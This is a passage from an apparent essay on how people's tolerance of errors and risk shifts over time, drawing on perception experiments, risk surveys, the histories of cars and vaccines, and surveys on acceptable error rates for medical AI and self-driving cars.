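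In later versions of the experiment, students still called more of the in-between dots blue as blue dots became rarer, even when the researchers told them this would happen, or asked them to be consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent students. When the researchers instead increased the share of blue dots from 6% to 50%, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

In another study, closer to a safety decision, the team asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 proposals for experiments. Some proposals were harmless, some were clearly unethical, and some were in between, such as giving people a plant as an itch remedy when it would really make them itch. For half of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected more of the in-between proposals than they had at the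 start.

If people judge AI in the same way, they will tighten their standards as it improves. Once invented facts become rare, a user might start to count a vague sentence or a missing source as an error. The user could then report as many errors as before, even though the answers are better. The harsher votes on Chatbot Arena would fit this pattern. But the experiment in which blue dots became more common suggests that people would stop counting minor flaws if AI got worse, so prevalence-induced concept change doesn't always make people stricter.

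Later research has confirmed the basic effect and found limits to it. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports two experiments that replicated the shift with colors, and range-frequency theory predicted its size. The theory also suggests a way to prevent the shift. According to Albrecht and Spektor, when Levari (2022) made one category both rarer and more extreme, so that in-between cases kept their relative position, the effect shrank or disappeared.

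In the earlier example, the flawed answer's overall badness rose from 0.5 to 0.7 when serious errors became rare. If the worst of those rare errors scored 25 instead of 10, the flawed answer would be only a fifth of the way along the range, and its badness would drop to 0.55. A few AI disasters might therefore keep people tolerant of everyday errors, even as those errors became rarer.

Feedback can reverse the effect. Radiologists and baggage screeners have the opposite problem to Levari's students, because people searching for something rare tend to overlook it. To find out why the results differ, Levari joined researchers who study this problem and repeated the dot experiment online (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021, *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*). They analyzed the answers of 51 people, who each did the task both with and without feedback on whether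 their answers were right. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue when they had no feedback, but fewer when they had it.

This could happen with AI answers. Suppose a person checks 1,000 answers, overlooking 10% of the bad ones and wrongly rejecting 10% of the good ones. If 500 answers are bad, the person overlooks 50 and wrongly rejects 50. If the number of bad answers then falls to 100, the person overlooks 10 and wrongly rejects 90. Someone who gets feedback will learn that nine out of ten of their mistakes are now false alarms, and may become more reluctant to reject anything. Someone without feedback notices only that they are rejecting fewer answers than before, and may suspect they are being too lenient.

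The same improvement in AI could make some users stricter and others more lenient. A programmer who suspects a bug in AI-written code can run the code to find out, but a student who doubts a chatbot's account of a medieval battle may never learn whether the doubt was justified. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that the student is more likely than the programmer to become stricter as errors get rarer.

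Albrecht and Spektor found something similar in a small neural network trained on correct labels. When one category became rare, the network recognized only 61% of the rarer items but nearly all of the common ones, and it did not widen the rare category as people do. They also point to research in which people's judgments of women's bodies shifted with prevalence but their judgments of men's bodies did not, which suggests that prior beliefs matter too. People with firm ideas about what AI should be able to do might therefore shift less.

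We also don't know how long the shifts last. The students judged their dots and proposals in a single session, while people use AI for years. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, and rated AI-generated ideas each time. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general change. Individual ratings were so noisy that one person's rating would have had to move by about 4.4 points for us to be confident that their view had changed. Despite its title, the paper is better evidence that people rate inconsistently than that their judgment drifts.

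### Errors that nobody notices

In the updating rule, x includes only the failures that a user notices. An unnoticed error may even raise the user's expectations, because the user counts the wrong answer as a right one.

Suppose a chatbot gets ten answers in a hundred wrong and a user notices eight of them, so the user's reference level settles at 8%. A new version writes more convincingly, so the user notices only two errors in a hundred answers, although it still makes ten. With k = 0.3, the user's reference level falls to 6.2%, then 4.9%, then 4.1%. The user now expects about half as many errors as before and may be quick to complain about obvious ones, but the system is no safer. If the new version got 15 answers wrong and the user still noticed only two, the reference level would fall in the same way, so the user's stated standard would become stricter even though they were putting up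 with 50% more errors in practice.

Whether people notice an error depends partly on what they already believe. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants rated an AI system that judged whether situations on railway tracks were dangerous. The researchers expected people to disagree about what was dangerous, so they sorted each decision by whether the participant agreed with it. The same decision could therefore count as a mistake for one person and a correct answer for another.

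People may also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people labeling examples missed an average of 51.1% of the target cases when only 10% of the examples were targets. Combining several people's judgments usually reduces mistakes, but it did not help when most individuals missed the case. If users of AI are similar, a system that gets 10% of its answers wrong could seem to get only about 5% wrong, and having more people check the answers might not help.

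People also give some noticed errors more weight than others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier work by Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it failed at tasks described as easy than at tasks described as difficult or impossible. A system that stops failing at easy tasks but keeps failing at difficult ones could therefore gain more trust than its improvement deserves. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be the ones that users can't spot.

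Even an obvious mistake by an AI may have little effect on its own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants estimated a probability, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their estimate. The researchers looked at cases where a participant was at least 90% sure of something, the AI contradicted it and the participant barely changed their estimate. On the next task, these participants moved toward the AI's recommendation by 0.7 percentage points less than they otherwise would have, controlling for differences between people, rounds and recommendations. Two other measures of revision showed no clear effect.

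Hidden errors can come to light all at once, for instance when researchers publish an audit. A user who has come to expect an error rate of about 4% would then learn that the true rate is 10%, and might reasonably think the system had got worse, although it had been wrong that often all along.

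## Did people come to accept more harm from earlier technologies?

The studies of dots, headlines and weather covered minutes, weeks or a few years. Cars and vaccines have been around long enough for people's standards to change more than once, and not always in the same direction. In surveys 35 years apart, researchers asked people how much risk they would accept from the same list of technologies.

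### The same questions in 1978 and 2013

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues published a survey of 76 people in Oregon, who were members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organization) or members' husbands. It covered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food coloring to handguns and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

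In the 2013 version, one group of participants ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. A second group did the same for benefits to society. Everyone then said whether the current risk of each item was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be. "Acceptable" meant that the risk was not necessarily ideal, but that more safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve.

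Participants who thought a risk was too high also said how many times safer the item would have to be to be acceptable. Dividing the perceived risk by this factor gives a score for acceptable risk. Nuclear power, for example, had a perceived risk of 64, and participants thought it should be about 2.5 times safer, so its acceptable risk was about 25.

Americans appeared far more accepting of risk in 2013 than in 1978. The share of judgments that a risk was too high fell from 50% to 25.8%, while the share that it was acceptable rose from 40% to 66.4%. The remaining judgments, 10% in 1978 and 7.7% in 2013, were that the item could be riskier.

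But many of the risks had also shrunk. Suppose someone accepts up to five deaths a year per 100,000 people from an activity. They will call it too risky if it kills ten and acceptable if it later kills four, though their standard hasn't changed. Fox-Glassman and Weber think this is probably the main reason for the change. They note that the share of Americans who smoke fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011, and that firearm deaths fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011.

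The two groups of participants were also quite different. Fischhoff's team described the League as "a generally liberal, environmentally minded group", and its members might have wanted more safety than most Americans did even in 1978. The 2013 participants leaned toward the Democrats too, but they came from all over the country and agreed with each other less.

Surveying different people can change the answers a great deal. *Rating the Risks*, an early report on this research, compares how League members, students and members of the Active Club, a community service organization, ranked the same 30 items. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first for risk, while the Active Club ranked it eighth. Groups surveyed around the same time can disagree that much, so a difference between League members in the 1970s and online workers in 2013 may have little to do with the years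 in between.

People's rankings of the items hardly changed. The correlation between the 1978 and 2013 rankings was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Rankings don't show how much risk people accept overall, so these correlations are not evidence that attitudes to risk are stable, although they are sometimes interpreted that way. If everyone had come to accept twice as much risk from everything, the order would be the same.

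Comparing the levels item by item is harder. The highest average risk score was 250 in 1978 but only 77 in 2013, and in both years the scale started from whatever each participant thought least risky. An acceptable risk of 25 may therefore mean different amounts of danger in the two surveys. The factors are easier to compare, because "three times safer" means the same in any year, although three times safer than a 1978 car is not the same as three times safer than a 2013 one. These are some of the 2013 results, with the answers of people who had first rated risks before the slash and those of people who had first rated benefits after it:

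| Item | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 67.7 / 73.6 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 / 2.7 | 25.5 / 24.1 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 / 4.7 | 6.3 / 10.5 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 / 0.8 | 46.4 / 41.9 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 0.7 / 1.1 | 44.5 / 29.5 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 / 7.1 | 2.4 / 4.0 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 1.6 / 1.9 | 12.2 / 10.6 |

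Some of these numbers are hard to believe. Participants apparently thought handguns were the riskiest item on the list but already about as safe as they needed to be, while skiing should be 12 times safer. The factors are geometric means, which are less affected by extreme answers than ordinary averages are. Even if only half of the first group had thought skiing was too risky and the rest had found it acceptable, that half would typically have had to ask for it to be nearly 150 times safer. Perhaps they did, or perhaps some answers were listed next to the wrong items.

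In 1978, people wanted the biggest reductions in the risks they thought were greatest, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The modest link between benefit and acceptable risk in 1978 had also disappeared. Americans may have changed how they think about risk, but answers matched to the wrong items would produce the same pattern. The overall shares of "too high" and "acceptable" are safer to use because they don't depend on which answer belongs to which item.

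Later replications used bigger samples. In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 people about 24 activities and technologies, nine of them related to newer concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. Everyone rated both risks and benefits, so the researchers could compare the two ratings within each person. People who thought something was more beneficial also tended to think it was much less risky. Frank (2022) found the same for Covid-19 vaccines (a correlation of −0.62), vaccinations in general (−0.53) and handguns (−0.46) in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, a master's thesis that included items about the pandemic.

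These findings are about perceived risk and benefit, so they don't add a third date to the comparison of acceptable levels. But they suggest how tolerance could grow unnoticed. Someone who comes to love a technology may start to think it is safer, and then accept more harm from it while believing they accept the same amount as before.

No one has yet measured the trend well. Two small surveys of different kinds of people are the closest we have to a long time series. Toby Wise, who reviewed the plan for Frank's study, wrote that nobody had yet attempted a replication of the 1978 survey that was large enough or that registered its methods in advance (reviews in Chambers, 2022, *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*).

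### Familiarity, choice and dread

The 1978 survey became famous more for explaining why people fear some risks more than others, and less for measuring how much risk they accepted. Participants rated each item on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was and whether people took it voluntarily. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, and two underlying dimensions accounted for most of the differences. Researchers call one unknown risk, which is high for dangers that seem new, delayed and poorly understood. The other, dread risk, is high for dangers that seem catastrophic, deadly and frightening at a gut level.

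The same two dimensions appeared in 2013, and Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found them again with their updated list, though less clearly in the answers of individuals than in the averages. What changed was where the 30 items stood. In this table, each figure is the average rating for all of them on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Characteristic | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| New (1) to old (7) | 4.41 | 5.33 |
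| Known precisely (1) to not known (7) by the people exposed | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 3.24 | 2.85 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 3.73 | 4.32 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 2.50 | 3.19 |
| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 2.85 | 2.84 |

People in 2013 thought the risks were older, better known, more voluntary and easier to control. All of this should make the risks easier to accept, and Fox-Glassman and Weber give growing familiarity as a second likely reason why more of them had become acceptable. But the average dread rating did not change, and it should have dropped if living with a technology for decades simply made people less afraid of it.

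The average also obscures changes in both directions. Participants in 2013 saw planes, cars and other kinds of transportation as less dreadful than the 1978 participants had. The largest fall was for commercial aviation, which had become much safer. But they saw vaccines and school football as more dreadful and less well understood. Football had been around as long as planes, but its risks became, in a sense, less familiar when people learned about the effects of concussion.

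In 1978 nuclear power stood out from the other items as both unusually mysterious and unusually dreaded. By 2013 about ten items seemed at least as mysterious, but people still dreaded nuclear power the most and wanted it to be more than twice as safe. *Rating the Risks* gives an idea of what people feared in the early years. When researchers asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000.

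Voluntary risks are easier to accept, too, though the size of the effect is disputed. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated from accident statistics that people will tolerate about 1,000 times more risk from something they choose, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein replied in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s, that choice did not stand out in this way in surveys. Familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to affect what people would accept. Dread mattered most. The more people dreaded something, the more they wanted it regulated and its risk reduced.

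It is difficult to say how much each characteristic matters by itself. In 2013, items that people thought were involuntary or new also seemed riskier to them, once the other ratings were taken into account. So did items they thought were easier to control, which is the opposite of what one would expect. With only 30 items and nine overlapping ratings, estimates like these are fragile. (The more voluntary an item seemed, for example, the more controllable it tended to seem as well.)

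Dread also affects what happens after an accident. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania killed nobody at the time, yet it transformed the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people react partly to what an accident implies about future trouble. People learn little about trains from a crash, but they may see a small failure in a technology they don't understand as a warning of a big one.

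If AI is similar, people will get used to its mistakes unevenly. They may stop noticing when a chatbot garbles a recipe, because chatbots are familiar and they chose to ask one. But they may object for much longer to the failures of an AI system that a hospital uses to decide who gets a bed, since the patient neither knows the system well nor chose to use it.

### Cars

Americans were once much angrier about road deaths. The historian Peter Norton describes their reaction in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). Most of the people cars killed in cities in the early 1920s were pedestrians, and many were children, who were used to playing in the street. Newspapers printed cartoons of drivers as killers, and cities held safety parades and put up monuments to the dead children. In 1923, more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law requiring every car to have a device limiting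 its speed to 25 miles an hour.

Car dealers and motor clubs campaigned against the proposal, and voters rejected it. The proposal also frightened the industry into organizing nationally. Over the next few years the industry popularized the word "jaywalker" ("jay" was slang for a country bumpkin), pressed cities to restrict where people could cross the road, and supplied newspapers with accident reports that tended to blame the pedestrian. By about 1930, in Norton's account, most people had come to think of streets as places for cars. By then, annual road deaths in the United States had risen from about 12,000 in 1920 to about 31,000.

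Only part of this apparent loosening could be drift. Cars had become more useful because far more people owned them, and they killed fewer people per mile driven in the United States. People had also worked hard to bring the change about, and much of what they changed was who got blamed for a death. If a car killed a child who ran into the road, people in 1920 were likely to blame the driver, while people in 1930 were more likely to blame the child or the parents.

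Companies can try something similar with AI. If the small print tells users to check every answer, a company can blame an invented fact on the user who didn't check it, rather than on the product. The Munich court rejected this argument from Google. A court or a public that accepted it would be tolerating more AI failure without ever having agreed to a higher error rate.

Norton's evidence comes largely from newspapers, officials and campaigners. It shows how the public argument changed, but it doesn't directly show how many deaths ordinary people would accept. Nobody surveyed people about this at the time.

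Americans later stopped tolerating some kinds of harm from cars. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader blamed deaths on the design of cars, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new ones. By then most American adults had grown up with cars. If each generation simply accepted the conditions it was born into, they should have been less likely to object than people who remembered streets without cars.

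The rate of road deaths in the United States fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to about 5.5 in 1966, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. But Americans were driving so much more that the annual total almost quadrupled, to about 51,000. The public became less tolerant of road deaths while the rate was falling and the total was rising, so a falling error rate in AI may not keep people satisfied if they hear about more and more errors.

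Attitudes to drunk driving changed even more. In 1980 Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving after a drunk driver killed her 13-year-old daughter. The group told victims' stories, watched how courts sentenced offenders, and lobbied for stricter laws. Many states once presumed drivers were drunk only at a blood alcohol level of 0.15%. By 2004 every state had a limit of 0.08%, and Utah has since lowered its limit to 0.05%. Crashes involving a drunk driver killed about 21,000 people in 1982 and about 12,400 in 2023, although Americans drove roughly twice as many miles in 2023.

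Other road deaths never got the same attention. Drivers killed about 4,100 pedestrians in the United States in 2009 and about 7,500 in 2022, without an outcry like that of the 1920s. So Americans have become stricter about one kind of road death while tolerating more pedestrian deaths.

Some psychologists think people have a blind spot about cars. In 2023, Ian Walker, Alan Tapp and Adrian Davis published a survey of 2,157 British adults in which each person saw one of two versions of a statement. 75% agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe in the fumes, but only 17% agreed with the version about driving. Respondents were also readier to accept serious injury as a natural part of driving than of working. Walker and colleagues call this blind spot motonormativity. A 2025 follow-up by Walker and Marco te Brömmelstroet found it in Britain, the United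 States and the Netherlands.

Not all of that gap is prejudice, because a ban on driving in cities would burden most people more than a ban on smoking there, so someone could consistently support one and oppose the other. The paired questions show that people apply a different standard to cars, but they don't show how people came to have it. To show that the standard gradually changed, researchers would have to ask the same pairs of questions again over many years.

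The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Americans in the 2013 risk survey thought motor vehicles should be five to eight times safer, if the figures are right. People who complain about almost any limit on driving may sincerely tell a researcher that they want fewer deaths.

### Vaccines

A vaccine's success can make people less tolerant of the harm it causes. A disease might seriously harm 1,000 of every million children if nobody had the vaccine. If the vaccine cuts this to five but seriously harms ten children itself, parents would see twice as much harm from the vaccine as from the disease, and might reasonably wonder why it is needed. The ten injuries should be weighed against the 995 that the vaccine prevents, but nobody can see those, and parents too young to remember the disease before the vaccine never saw how much harm it did.

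In 1974 about 80% of children in Japan were getting the whooping cough vaccine, and the country had 393 cases of the disease and no deaths. That winter two infants died after being vaccinated. Health authorities briefly suspended the vaccine, many parents and doctors then avoided it, and by 1976 only about 10% of infants were getting it. In 1979 Japan had about 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. Vaccination rates also collapsed in Britain in the mid-1970s, after doctors published reports of brain damage in vaccinated children, and large epidemics followed.

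Polio vaccines in the United States allow a closer comparison because the disease stayed the same throughout. In 1952, polio paralyzed more than 21,000 Americans. In 1955, batches of a new vaccine from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten. The government halted the vaccination program but restarted it within weeks, and millions of parents still had their children vaccinated.

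People came to accept less harm from polio vaccines after 1955, when they had accepted hundreds of injuries. By the 1990s polio no longer spread in the United States, but the oral vaccine then in use caused about eight cases of paralysis a year. John Salamone, whose son had caught polio from it, campaigned with other parents for a change. In 2000 the country stopped using the oral vaccine and returned to an injected one that cannot cause the disease.

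This tightening was mostly a justified revision, because American children in 2000 were in very little danger of catching polio in any other way and doctors had a safer vaccine to offer them. A country where polio still spread might well have chosen differently. The Japanese parents' situation was different, because the disease was rare only as long as most of them kept vaccinating. They took its absence for granted and overlooked the vaccine's role in it. That is much closer to a shifted baseline, although the deaths and the news coverage would also have frightened parents who remembered the disease well.

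The 2013 survey is consistent with this. Participants rated vaccinations among the lowest items on the list for risk and among the highest for benefit, yet still wanted them to be almost twice as safe. They also thought scientists understood the risks of vaccines much better than the people exposed to them did. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe this gap in understanding as the largest for any item, but their own figures show larger gaps for food coloring and antibiotics. The gap may therefore have less to do with vaccine controversies than with people swallowing or injecting things without knowing what is in them.

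AI could end up in the same position if it prevents harm that people then forget. Suppose software that checks prescriptions stops thousands of dangerous mix-ups a year and causes a few dozen of its own. After ten years, young doctors and their patients would know only about the mix-ups it causes. They might demand a standard so strict that hospitals would stop using the software, and the old mix-ups would come back.

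### Rising incomes

People also tend to want more safety as they get richer. Economists measure this with the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people will trade for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $500 a year to do a job that will kill one more of them, on average, each year. Together they get $5 million for one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $5 million, although that isn't the amount for which any of them would agree to die.

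In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (2004), Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn estimated how the value of a statistical life changed in the United States by comparing workers' pay with the rate of fatal accidents in their industries at ten-year intervals. The value rose by 1.5% to 1.7% for every 1% increase in national income per person. At 1.6%, doubling income would roughly triple the amount employers must pay workers to take a given risk.

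Workplaces became much safer over those 40 years. When workers want three times as much money to accept a danger, employers have three times as much reason to remove it. Standards therefore tightened without a scandal or a campaign, and without anyone needing to remember how dangerous factories used to be. This is a fairly pure case of justified revision. The new fact is that people have more money, so a bit of extra pay matters less to them than it used to.

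The size of the effect is uncertain. In 2003, W. Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy reviewed studies from many countries and estimated that a 1% rise in income increased the value of a statistical life by only about 0.5% to 0.6%. At that rate, doubling income would raise it by about half. All such estimates also assume that workers know how dangerous their jobs are and could get safer ones. If workers take dangerous jobs because they have no alternative, their choice reveals little about how much risk they find acceptable.

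Income may affect standards for AI in a similar way, but probably only for failures that could seriously harm people. A richer person will pay more to avoid a fatal mistake by a self-driving car, but it is less obvious that they will be stricter about a badly written email.

### Why the histories differ

Forgetting what came before a technology can make people more or less tolerant of it. Americans who grew up after 1930 were more tolerant of traffic because they did not remember streets where children could play. Parents in the 1970s did not remember wards full of children with whooping cough, which made them less tolerant of the vaccine. The effect of forgetting on standards for AI will therefore depend on whether the AI replaced something better or something worse, which will differ from one use to the next.

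Who gets hurt also matters. In the early 1920s, most city dwellers were more likely to be hit by a car than to own one. As ownership spread, more of them stood to lose from a speed limit and could imagine being the driver who hit someone as well as the person hit. Pedestrians also had nobody to bargain with, whereas factory workers could ask for more pay for the danger they faced.

AI also spreads its benefits and harms unevenly. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a search engine has usually had plenty of useful ones, and may decide that it is still worth using. The publisher in Munich was called a scammer and got no benefit in return, and it went to court. If standards for AI do loosen, this suggests that users will relax theirs sooner than people harmed by AI they didn't use, provided those people find out what happened and can do something about it.

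Organized groups often decided which harms the public kept noticing. Motor clubs helped make pedestrian deaths seem ordinary, while Mothers Against Drunk Driving made drunk-driving deaths seem outrageous. Speeding involves the same vehicles and roads as drunk driving, and many of the same victims. In 2023, crashes in which someone was speeding killed about 11,800 Americans, almost as many as drunk driving did. Yet no group of comparable size has campaigned against speeding, and many people who would never drive drunk readily admit to driving at 80 miles an hour.

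That doesn't prove the campaign made the difference. A breath test clearly distinguishes drunk drivers from sober ones, and people may think drinking before driving is wrong in a way that hurrying is not. Groups can also keep public attention on a harm long after it has become rare, or draw attention to one that isn't real, as some campaigners against vaccines have done. But the parents who campaigned about the oral polio vaccine were right that it was paralyzing children, and they could identify the children it had paralyzed.

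Most AI errors have no such victims. A wrong date in a summary, a fake reference or a slightly worse answer from a helpline wastes a few minutes of each person's time, and many people never find out about the error. Deaths that people can trace to an AI system are more likely to prompt a campaign, so people could become less tolerant of rare disasters while accepting more everyday mistakes.

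## How much error do people accept from AI today?

Nobody asked Americans in 1920 how many road deaths they would accept, so we can only guess how far their standards moved. Researchers have started asking about AI much earlier in its adoption. Most of the studies that obtained a number or threshold from people are about medicine or driving, and hardly any are about everyday chatbots, which far more people use.

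### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A medical test's sensitivity is the share of ill people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Adjusting a system to miss fewer ill people usually makes it raise more false alarms, which lowers its specificity, so a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes people will accept.

Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, asked about both. In 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. It described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain to refer, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). Respondents read how well humans do each task, then gave the largest number of cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.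 For chest pain, the human was a nurse:

| Chest pain | Nurse | Physicians' minimum for AI | Public's minimum for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, out of 100 (sensitivity) | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients correctly not referred, out of 100 (specificity) | 34 | 50 | 50 |

For sore throats and ECGs, both groups also wanted the AI to do better than people. Arvidsson and colleagues note that many existing systems don't meet these thresholds, though newer ones are getting closer.

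The public's standard allows no missed emergencies but many false alarms. If 1,000 people with chest pain contacted a clinic and 100 of them needed emergency care, the nurse would miss 16 emergencies and refer 594 people unnecessarily. An AI that only just met the public's standard would miss nobody and refer 450 people unnecessarily. The public would accept this 45% error rate because every mistake would be a false alarm. An AI that missed nobody could still be useless. Rasmus Arvidsson, a general practitioner, explains in University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI can easily avoid missing anyone: "just make it say that everyone is sick".

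A demand for zero misses is also an awkward baseline for measuring drift, because it can only stay the same or loosen. The public's figure is presumably a median, since an average of 100% would mean that practically everyone demanded perfection. A median would stay at 100% until about half the public accepted some misses, so a repeat survey would need to report the full distribution of answers. The response rates were only 31% for the public and 45% for the physicians, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

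Interviews suggest why people prefer false alarms to missed cancers. Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024), in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, spoke to 16 women at a Stockholm hospital that was testing AI on breast scans. The women expected more from an AI than from a radiologist, and said they would rather worry through extra scans than have a cancer overlooked. They doubted that AI could reason about a scan and connect it with other facts about the patient, as they thought people could. Many would still accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists do. But 13 of the 16 had never been called back after a scan, so most were accepting a kind of error they had not experienced. Those who had been called back, or had found a lump, described the experience as very stressful.

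Some people ask for near perfection. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies, describes people who thought AI should work "flawlessly". In *Healthcare Providers' Perceptions and Multi-Level Determinants of Adoption*, a study of ECG software in Ethiopia, one health worker said the ideal accuracy was about 99%.

How researchers ask the question also affects the answers. *Radiologists' Expectations of Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer Imaging* gave 161 people five choices for sensitivity, from 80% to 99%, so nobody could choose 100% or anything below 80%. The Swedish respondents could name any number, but they saw the nurse's score first, and some may have thought AI should exceed it. A later survey would have to use the same format, or a difference caused by the wording could be mistaken for a change in public attitudes.

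### More forgiveness for colleagues

A radiology department in Copenhagen found the same double standard among its own staff. It had just begun using an AI to diagnose knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, and the AI got the first patient wrong. The team was surprised by how skeptical this made them, and wondered how often the AI should be allowed to fail. They polled 44 staff members at a meeting in February 2022. On average, respondents would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023, *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*).

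In earlier tests, people made errors in 10% to 14% of such cases and this AI made errors in 13%. The error rate that staff accepted from colleagues was therefore close to the actual rate, while the rate they accepted from the AI was only about half its actual rate. If the department had enforced the 6.8% limit, it would have had to switch off a system that made about as many errors as the people it was helping.

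The poll was small and informal, and everyone answered the question about humans first. Lenskjold and colleagues also excluded a 45th person, who would have accepted a 30% error rate from people and 80% from AI. Including that person raises the average to 11.7% for people and 8.4% for AI, and narrows the gap from 4.5 percentage points to 3.3. Individual answers varied too widely to treat 6.8% as the acceptable error rate for AI, even in this department.

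Lenskjold and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Human coworkers have built up goodwill, and an AI has none. An AI's mistakes can be hard to predict or explain. Most approved medical AI also cannot learn on the job, so it will read the same X-ray the same way however long it is used. That last reason seems a good one to me, though it is neither for nor against AI as such. Forgiving a trainee's mistake helps to produce a better doctor, but a fixed program will keep making the same mistake.

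Patients show a similar preference when they aren't told how accurate physicians or AI are. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* surveyed 524 American adults in November 2025. Of these, 63% put the most trust in a physician who diagnoses without AI, 27% in a physician who diagnoses first and then asks AI for a second opinion, and 8% in AI that diagnoses first and has a physician check the result.

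### The same question five years apart

Researchers have rarely repeated a survey question about acceptable AI error, but they have asked Australian dermatologists twice. In 2019, *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) asked 632 eye doctors, radiologists, radiation oncologists and dermatologists how good an AI would have to be, with choices ranging from better than the best specialist to equal to the worst. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) asked dermatologists the same question in April and May 2024.

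Partridge and colleagues report that 52% wanted AI that supports a diagnosis to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, down from 63%. That looks like loosening. But eight of the 122 people in the later survey skipped the question, while the earlier survey counted only complete responses. Leaving out the blanks gives a fairer comparison:

| AI's error rate must be | 2019 (97 dermatologists) | 2024 (114 dermatologists) |
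|---|---|---|
| Lower than the best dermatologist's | 30.9% | 23.7% |
| Equal to the best dermatologist's | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| Either of these | 62.9% | 56.1% |

With samples this small, a drop of 7 points could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 6.5. (Scheetz and colleagues' text appears to swap the figures for dermatologists and radiologists. The 30.9% must belong to the dermatologists, because 30 out of 97 is 30.9% and no whole number of them gives the other figure, 23.9%.)

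The groups match fairly well, since both surveys went to fellows and trainees of the same professional college. Fewer than one in six responded each time, though, and nobody knows how many people answered both. Answers to a second question, about AI for screening, can't be compared because the 2019 question was about disease screening in general and the 2024 question was about melanoma screening by health workers who aren't specialists.

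Over the same period, the share of dermatologists who had ever used AI in their work rose from 14% to 43% for clinical tasks alone. If using AI quickly made people more tolerant of its errors, the standard should have dropped more clearly. But this is a weak test, because most of the users had tried AI only rarely. The standard is also relative to the best dermatologists, so it would move if they got better or worse.

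French heart specialists seem less demanding. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 48% of cardiologists would accept AI that was as good as the average clinician, while 28% wanted expert performance and 7% wanted something better still. The difference may be due to the French researchers offering different choices. Cardiologists have also used software that reads ECGs for decades, but the Swedish survey gives a reason to doubt that they have got used to its mistakes. Swedish physicians trusted ECG software about as much as they trusted chatbots, which had been around for less than three years.

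### How safe a self-driving car must be

People also want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, and the usual estimate is four to five times as safe. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) produced that estimate from a survey of 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar answer.

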